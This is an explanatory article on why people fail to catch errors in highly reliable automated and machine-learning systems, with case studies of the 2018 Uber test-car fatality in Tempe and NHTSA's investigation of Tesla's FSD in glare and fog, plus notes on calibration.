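# Control problems from autonomy granted to machine-learning systems

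## Why people fail to catch the errors of reliable machines

In the study of automation, the control problem is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable but imperfect automatic system to stop catching its failures. It can affect airline pilots who monitor an autopilot and drivers whose cars do most of the steering. They supervise the machine because it sometimes fails, but it fails so rarely that they gradually stop looking, or they still look but trust the machine over what they see.

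Since the late 1970s, psychologists and engineers have studied why people miss the errors of reliable machines, mainly in aircraft, ships, cars and industrial plants. The problem now also arises with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote by hand. These systems drive cars, transcribe conversations between doctors and patients, and carry out tasks on people's computers, usually with an overseer whose job is to watch, approve or correct what they do. How much control the overseer loses as the system gains freedom depends on how the system errs and on how a long run of good performance affects the person watching.

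The name causes some confusion because writers on advanced AI use "the control problem" for the question of how to make a very powerful machine do what people actually want. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) links that question to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and illustrates it with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water, notices at once that something is wrong but cannot stop it, and ends up with two brooms when he chops it in half. The overseer of an autopilot has a different problem, because he can easily switch the machine off but doesn't notice when he should.

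### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It mostly concerns process plants, where computers handled normal running and people stood by for everything else. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic part in case it fails.

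This led to her main irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but automation leaves them with less skill and a heavier workload. In manually run plants, operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to an emergency has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

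"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes weaknesses in the obvious fixes. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms stay in practice, but those running the most successful systems rarely have to intervene, so these systems may need the largest investment in training.

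Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to this argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* because society had come to depend so heavily on complex technology. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

### Capacity, attention, attitude and skill

The control problem has four parts. They are different failings that make one another worse, and fixing one may not fix the others.

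The first reason is limited human capacity, which no amount of diligence can overcome. If a computer has the job because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The overseer can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In high-frequency trading, for example, a system can execute many more trades in the time a supervisor needs to diagnose a fault. Bainbridge wrote that the overseer "has been given an impossible task." She added that if the computer has the job because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

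People's attention lapses even when they have ample capacity for the task. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Gawron's survey of research on cockpit automation, *Automation in Aviation* (2019), includes a more recent example in which 18 airline pilots in a simulator reported that 21 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when the flight went to plan, compared with 7 percent when it did not.

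After a long run of correct outputs, overseers also come to believe that checking is wasted effort. Automation complacency is the reduced checking that results, and automation bias is following a system's output against other available evidence. Child-welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, felt tempted to move their own risk estimates towards a model's score. Complacency seems to begin with a belief that the system is reliable, though it can look like inattention. People neglect an automated task in favour of their other work when they think the automation is reliable enough to leave alone, and they generally detect failures better when it becomes less reliable. Experts are about as prone to complacency as novices, and training does little to remove it.

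The last part is whether the operator's skills are up to date. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator overcorrects and makes the process oscillate, and it is then hard to tell whether the plant or the operator is at fault. The evidence from pilots is mixed about which skills fade. Gawron describes a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They had kept their instrument scan and manual control but had lost some thinking skills. They navigated less well by radio beacon than with the flight computer, and they were worse at recognising failures without automation. However, a study of 110 professional pilots found weaker manual flying among those who used automation. Losing thinking skills is probably more serious for an overseer, who must recognise a failure before correcting it.

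### Why learned systems repeat their errors

A tired clerk who mistypes one number in a thousand makes random errors. These can occur in any entry, but they tend to cancel out in a large total, and rechecking the entry usually corrects them. A systematic error recurs with the same kind of input or situation, so it does not average out, and running the system again on the same case usually repeats it. If a company installs the same software in ten thousand machines, all of them will have the error.

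Learned systems are prone to systematic errors because of how they acquire their behaviour. One cause is a gap in the training data. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes automated agents that replace human staff at an essential public service. If the developers trained the agents on the prestige variety of a language, but the people who most need welfare speak only a colloquial variety, the service repeatedly fails the same people.

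Another cause is a misleading correlation. If cows stand on grass in nearly every training photograph, a system may learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize cows on a beach. Testing it on similar photographs would not reveal the problem.

Conditions unlike the training data are a third cause, and standard tests can hide them. Developers commonly measure accuracy on data held back from training. Tan and Taeihagh point out that this assumes the system will work in conditions like those in the data, which is often untrue. The risk is greater in more open settings. A cleaning robot in a park, for example, has to cope with weather, seasons and uneven ground that a robot in an apartment never meets.

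A system can be accurate on average and still fail often in one kind of situation. Suppose a system errs in 1 case in 1,000, and all its errors fall in a situation that accounts for 1 case in 500. The system is wrong half the time in that situation, but its overall accuracy is still 99.9 percent. An overseer who has not yet encountered the situation has seen only correct answers.

Handwritten programs also make systematic errors, but a programmer can find the faulty rule by reading the code. Nobody wrote the rule that a learned system follows, so its overseer often cannot say in advance where the errors lie. The errors can also be hard to recognize, because a learned system can give a wrong answer in exactly the same form as a right one. Bainbridge held that automatic systems should fail obviously, and she noted that even ordinary controllers can hide a fault by compensating for it until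 the fault is beyond control.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the range of decisions a system may take and carry out without a person's approval. The best-known way of grading it comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. People at the time tended to speak of systems as either automated or not. The scale put ten steps between a person who does everything and a computer that does everything. In substance, and following the later wording that Gawron reproduces, the steps are these:

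| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
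| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

An overseer can have three different roles on this scale. At Level 5, the system acts only with the person's approval. At Levels 6 and 7, the system acts on its own and the person steps in when something looks wrong. At Level 10, the person has no part in the decision, even if they are present. Gawron reports an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that compared how well people performed after the automation failed under five such arrangements. Those who had been working manually gave the most correct responses, and those who had been under full automation gave the fewest.

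For road vehicles the usual scale is a different one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, sets out six levels:

| Level | Official name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives, with help in both, and watches the road throughout |
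| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Rides, within a limited area or set of conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Rides, anywhere |

The limited conditions at Level 4 are an example of an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather or tasks for which the designers built a system. A Level 3 system also works only within its domain and hands control back at the edge, while a Level 5 system has no such limit.

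The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes the levels below it as "You Drive, You Monitor", and *Driving Automation Definitions* treats anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving. A Level 2 car may make every small steering adjustment itself for an hour, which would put it fairly high on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. That older scale grades who decides and who gets told, while the SAE levels grade who has to watch the road and who has to step in.

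SAE's levels also describe the role that the design expects a person to play, not what the person actually does. Under the standard, a driver who fails to monitor the road keeps the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it." *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review from Virginia Tech, describes one study that found a 3.38 percent rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving and another in which two participants changed their seating position. A system's specified level is therefore poor evidence that a person is overseeing it.

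### The time a person has

Controllability is the degree to which a person can notice that a system is going wrong and correct or stop it before harm is done. For any particular failure it comes down to one inequality, with the clock starting when the system begins to go wrong:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the correction to work < time to harm

All four parts of the control problem increase the time a person needs to catch and correct a machine's error. Wandering attention and misplaced trust make people slower to notice the error, limited capacity makes them slower to decide what to do, and rusty skills make them slower to correct it or cause them to correct it badly. John McDermid makes much the same point in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), where he says that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill.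 He adds that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself, or the person may simply click "OK".

The time needed to correct an error after a system acts depends on the overseer's role. Someone who approves each action can notice an error and decide what to do before the system acts, though they may still approve carelessly. A supervisor has to notice, decide and intervene after the system has acted. If nobody is watching, the error may go unnoticed indefinitely.

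Level 3 cars offer the best measurements because they depend on a handover, the transfer of control from the system to the person. Researchers compare the takeover time, from the car's request until the driver has full control, with the time budget, from the request until the system reaches its limits. There is no generally accepted threshold for how long the budget should be. Hua and colleagues report an average takeover time of about 5.6 seconds when nothing is urgent, and cite studies that found a budget of around 7 seconds acceptable. The United Nations regulation for such cars requires 10 seconds. Some researchers think even that is too short for a driver who has been reading or using a tablet. In one simulator study, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to drive stably again. Drivers take over faster when the budget is shorter, but they do it less well.

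At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and over 1.4 kilometres in 40. These times all start when the car detects a problem and sounds an alert requesting that the driver take over. When a learned system misreads a scene and raises no alert, the driver has to notice the error unaided and may do so too late.

A machine can sometimes meet the inequality when a person cannot. McDermid gives the example of the stock market, where computerised systems suspend trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. Other systems cannot simply switch off and must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship several days to reach port. People then control such a system mostly through the earlier decision to allow it into use. Bainbridge argued that failures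 that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### When a better machine barely helps

A small calculation shows what the control problem can do to the benefits of a better machine. The figures are invented. System A errs once in 100 cases, and its overseer catches 90 percent of the errors. System B errs only once in 1,000 cases, but its overseer has grown used to its being right and catches 20 percent. The errors that get through are the error rate multiplied by the share that the overseer misses:

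System A: 1/100 × 10/100 = 1 in 1,000

System B: 1/1,000 × 80/100 = 1 in 1,250

Over 100,000 cases, System A makes 1,000 errors, and its overseer misses 100 of them. System B makes 100 errors, and its overseer misses 80. System B makes a tenth as many errors as System A, but the number that get past the overseer falls by only a fifth.

The size of this drop in the overseer's performance is an assumption, but research on complacency would predict a drop. At 100 cases a day, the first overseer meets an error about once a day and the second about once every ten days. Even the 90 percent is generous. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper on alarms in industrial plants by the consultancy exida, credits an operator with 90 percent success only if there are ample signs of trouble, the operator has the right training and monitors the process constantly, and there are more than 20 minutes to act, whereas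 a driver has seconds.

A machine and its overseer improve as a pair only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. From System A to System B, the error rate fell tenfold and the miss rate rose eightfold, from 10 to 80 percent. If System B had erred once in 500 cases, with the same inattentive overseer, 1 error in 625 cases would have got through, more than with System A. But because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 percent, a machine that errs less than once in 1,000 cases beats System A and its overseer even if nobody is watching. The automatic gearbox is roughly in this position. This is why proposed remedies include waiting for machines of that quality or giving the person a real share of the task.

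The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which an overseer adds errors by overruling a system that was right. It also assumes a single miss rate, which is risky when errors are systematic. Poor light that impairs a camera, for example, may also impair the driver's vision. Suppose half of System A's errors occur in a situation where its overseer catches none, and the overseer still catches 90 percent of the rest. Then 5.5 errors in every 1,000 cases get through, more than five times as many as in the first calculation.

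## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the system kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

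The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. It drove itself around a fixed 11.2-mile loop with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, but during testing Vasquez had to watch the road and keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The system had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When these detected an object, the software labelled it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path using a goal typical of that label (a vehicle usually continues along its lane) and the object's tracking history (its recorded past positions).

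Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and started again. It treated anything labelled "other" as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal, so the software could predict that she would cross only from her observed movement, and only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. It never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB reconstructed what it did instead from the car's own data:

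| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar makes the first detection; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Lidar detects a "new" object; predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicts that it will stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicts travel along the lane to the car's left |
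| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switches between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicts that it will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicts travel along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Object fully in the car's path; steering around it no longer possible; suppression of hard braking begins |
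| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun to slow before the alert, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

Herzberg was walking toward the Volvo's lane at a brisk, ordinary pace, and her successive positions would have shown this however the software classified her. But each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the road rather than across it.

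Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, cites the crash to argue that machine vision is brittle, meaning that it fails when conditions differ slightly from those it was trained on. Brittleness may explain the poor labels, but a wrong label hid the pedestrian's movement because of how engineers had designed the prediction software.

The error was also systematic. The software would have had the same problem with anyone who crossed away from a crosswalk and whom it could not label consistently. Its design did not account for jaywalkers, although Uber trained its operators to handle them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

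### Why the designers held back the brakes

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

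If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked up to Uber's limit only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Those limits mattered a great deal in Tempe. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began and needed about 21 metres to stop at that rate. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so with full braking the car might still have hit her, but at much less than 39 miles an hour.

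According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because the system, still in development, sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and Uber did not want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response. This was a reasonable worry, because a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB did not attribute these to needless braking.

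Any system that acts on uncertain evidence has to trade false alarms against misses. Suppose that a fleet's software flags 1,010 possible hazards in a month, of which 10 are real. It estimates how likely each one is to be real, and brakes hard if the estimate is above a threshold. Count each needless stop as a cost of 1 and each collision as a cost of 100. All the figures are invented:

| Threshold for hard braking | False alarms | Misses | Cost if nobody is watching | Cost if an operator catches 9 misses in 10 |
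|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 50 percent | 80 | 1 | 180 | 90 |
| 80 percent | 15 | 3 | 315 | 45 |
| 95 percent | 2 | 6 | 602 | 62 |

If nobody is watching, 50 percent is the best of these thresholds. If the designers expect an operator to catch nine misses in ten, 80 percent looks better, because the car makes far fewer needless stops and the operator catches most of the extra misses. But if they choose 80 percent and the operator has stopped watching, the penalty is 315, which is seven times what they planned for and higher than it would have been at 50 percent.

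Uber's one-second delay worked much like a higher threshold, since a false detection may disappear when the system checks again. It made the ride smoother, which gave the operator fewer reasons to stay alert. The car could handle whatever it recognised early, so she was left with the hardest hazards, which were detected late and ambiguously, such as a woman in a dark coat pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

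The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also restaged the crash with a real car and a dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

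### What the operator could have done

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5. Hulu's records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

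Vasquez told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. Green's *Death By Uber 1* gives another version, in which she was only listening to the show and was looking at a second phone with the messaging app that managers used.

Even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a bend beneath an overpass. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from her, just as she stepped into the lane to its left. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

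Green, a human-factors expert, objects that the police judged Vasquez by the standards of an ordinary driver, even though people who supervise automation are less vigilant and slower to respond. His objection is reasonable, but someone with a foot over the brake should respond faster than the Level 3 drivers in takeover studies. An operator also has to judge whether the car will handle the hazard itself. Uber expected its operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, and any time spent waiting to see whether the car would brake used up part of those 1.9 seconds.

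An attentive operator would still have had a good chance of avoiding the crash. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact, which left her almost no time to react, and the alert came too late to help any operator.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other monitored the system on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that the person at the wheel would call out a cyclist or a stop sign, and the other would confirm that the system had detected it. This routine kept both of them looking, and it could have exposed an unstable label while there was still time to act.

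Uber removed the second operator from its test cars in the autumn of 2017, less than five months before the crash. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one operator, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Employees told Wired that managers were pressing them to "crush miles", and some had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his fellow trainers were "very uneasy".

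The lone operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she looked away for other reasons. Operators told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate when the cars made frequent, dramatic mistakes. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and on her last trip the car prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds.

Uber had a camera pointing at every operator, but managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a performance award in late 2017. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives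 and lawyers to urge them to put a second operator back in each car.

Uber did so when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The programme never regained its former scale, and in 2020 Uber announced its sale to Aurora, another self-driving company.

### Who took the blame

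The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of Vasquez, who was distracted by her phone, to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, thought Uber had also been complacent in removing the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

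The criminal case concerned only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county's attorney, Polk (2019), who found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

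The case against the safety driver is that she knew the rule about phones and that watching the road was her job. Some of her colleagues judged her harshly. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph at the wheel, told Wired that her conduct was much worse than his.

Green argues that the authorities made the operator a scapegoat. He says the NTSB contradicted itself by describing her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and then naming it as the probable cause. He thinks investigators and the public tend to blame whoever is closest to an accident. The contradiction is less stark than he suggests, since the NTSB does not assign legal fault and it criticised Uber at length, though its wording did put the operator before the company.

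Vasquez was the person best placed to prevent the crash in the last few seconds, but among the least able to in the months before. She had no say in how the software tracked people, when it braked, whether the Volvo's own system stayed on or who sat beside her. Uber controlled all of these and had changed them all by the end of 2018. It had already tried punishing individual operators, but dismissing nine of them had not solved the problem.

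## Tesla's driver assistance in glare and fog: a system that does not know it cannot see

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, that steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets as well as highways. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. Unlike Uber's test car, FSD uses only cameras to detect its surroundings, and ordinary car owners supervise it rather than trained employees.

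Until 2021 Tesla's cars also had a forward-facing radar, which can detect a vehicle through fog or against a low sun. When Tesla began to drop the radar that year, it added "degradation detection" software, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the cameras' view and warn the driver to take over. This works only if the software detects the problem early enough for the driver to act.

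### What the regulator found

In October 2024 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened investigation PE24031. Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported.

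In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

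The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Some reports also came late. Tesla reported the Rimrock death in June 2024, seven months after it happened. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA (2025) identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes from several months or more earlier, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it says it has fixed.

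The day after it reported the death, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That is a weak claim even for those three, and it suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

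### The intervals that matter

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Most concern documents and design decisions, but one part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) breaks the problem down into times that Tesla should be able to measure:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| The fog, dust or glare first comes into view | The system recognises reduced visibility |
| The system recognises reduced visibility | It stays engaged or decides to disengage |
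| The system first detects reduced visibility | It alerts the driver |
| It alerts the driver | It disengages |

NHTSA also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers before the system disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The driver gets no alert in those conditions. For every crash, Tesla had to state the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

If the software takes eight seconds to detect fog and then gives the driver ten seconds' notice, a takeover study that starts timing at the alert would record the ten seconds but miss the eight that the car had already driven blind.

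Tesla's answer about the intervals was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those on individual crashes and the design of the alerts. By early December no public version of the answers had appeared, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case. The answers may never become public. Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier response, so the public file contains only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) in its place.

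### Two seconds at 70 miles an hour

A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres a second. If fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, the car reaches it in 1.9 seconds.

Drivers usually need longer than that to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds from the request to the driver's first action. Individual times vary widely. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control at 70 miles an hour when nothing was urgent.

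Reaction time is only part of the problem, because the car also needs room to stop. The table assumes steady braking at 0.8 g, which is reasonable on a dry road and optimistic on a wet one:

| Delay before braking | Distance covered at 70 mph before braking | Highest speed at which the car stops within 60 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 69 mph |
| 1.5 seconds (an alert driver) | 47 m | 47 mph |
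| 2.7 seconds (average in the pooled studies) | 85 m | 36 mph |
| 5.6 seconds (average when nothing is urgent) | 175 m | 22 mph |
| 10 seconds (the United Nations minimum for Level 3) | 313 m | 13 mph |

At 70 miles an hour, even a driver who braked instantly would not quite stop in time, and an attentive driver would hit the vehicle at about 62 miles an hour. A warning that comes when the obstacle appears is therefore too late to prevent a collision at this speed, so the car or its driver has to slow down when the fog appears. If the fog thickens over 300 metres, a warning at its near edge gives the driver nearly ten seconds before the thickest part, while one at its far edge gives none.

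These figures are somewhat unfair to FSD, because many takeover studies let drivers read or play games until the request came, while a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road. But the studies also gave drivers a clear request to take over, which several of the people in the nine crashes got too late or not at all.

Glare is different because a driver with sunglasses and a sun visor may see what the cameras cannot. If he sees a stopped car 200 metres ahead, he has over six seconds, enough to stop comfortably. But FSD normally brakes for stopped cars, so, like Uber's operators, he may wait to see whether it does. He cannot tell from the road that the cameras have missed the car this time.

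### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

Tesla's driver monitoring checks whether drivers are attentive by sensing force on the steering wheel and using a cabin camera, and warns them if they are not. In 2023 Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, to install software that better detects inattention. NHTSA is still investigating whether the recall was sufficient, according to Reuters (2026).

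A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver realises that the car can no longer detect the road. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. So the agency asked Tesla how FSD keeps drivers engaged when the monitoring system is not warning them.

It also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Tesla has not publicly explained why. It may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with alerts that rarely mattered, since people come to ignore those. But Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when a request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual, and a driver watching the road may not see a yellow message on a screen.

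Drivers' beliefs about the system also matter. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implied more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions." In another, Musk answered a user who asked about texting while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla states in smaller print on its website that FSD requires active supervision. A driver who had read only those statements by Tesla and Musk would have little reason to take over at the first sign of fog.

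### Why a model misjudges its own reliability

The degradation detector appears to be a learned system too. NHTSA asked for the size of its training data, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in it, and the threshold at which it triggers, for both an older version and a newer one called the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". A learned detector can have systematic errors, and this one depends on the same cameras as the driving software. An empty road in haze and a road where haze hides a stopped car can produce almost the same picture. A radar echo from a spot that looks empty in the picture would be evidence of an object hidden from the cameras.

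Engineers often start from a confidence score. A network that sorts images into classes computes a number z for each class and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of class k = exp(z for class k) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

The largest share serves as the network's confidence in its answer. But the shares add up to 1 whatever the image contains, so the largest share can be high even when the image shows something that was not in the network's training data.

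A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it gives 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

To measure the discrepancy, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. It also found that dividing every z by one number chosen on held-out data is a simple remedy. For one image classifier, this cut the average gap from over 16 percentage points to about 1.

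The remedy depends on the held-out data resembling what the model receives later. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test images by increasing amounts, including with artificial fog. Calibration and accuracy both deteriorated, and the correction fitted on clean images was not enough to restore calibration. Combining several separately trained networks reduced the deterioration but did not prevent it.

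Even good calibration may not help in fog, because it is an average over all conditions. Suppose a system reports 99 percent confidence on each of 1,000 camera frames, and gets 5 of the 990 clear frames and 5 of the 10 foggy ones wrong. It is right 990 times out of 1,000, as its confidence implies, but only half the time in fog. Looking at more frames does not solve this, because the dozens of frames a camera may take in two seconds all contain the same fog.

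Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to score how closely each input resembles the training data and flag those that score too low. The score may come from the model's confidence, the distance between the network's internal representations of the input and of training examples, or a second model that estimates how probable the input is.

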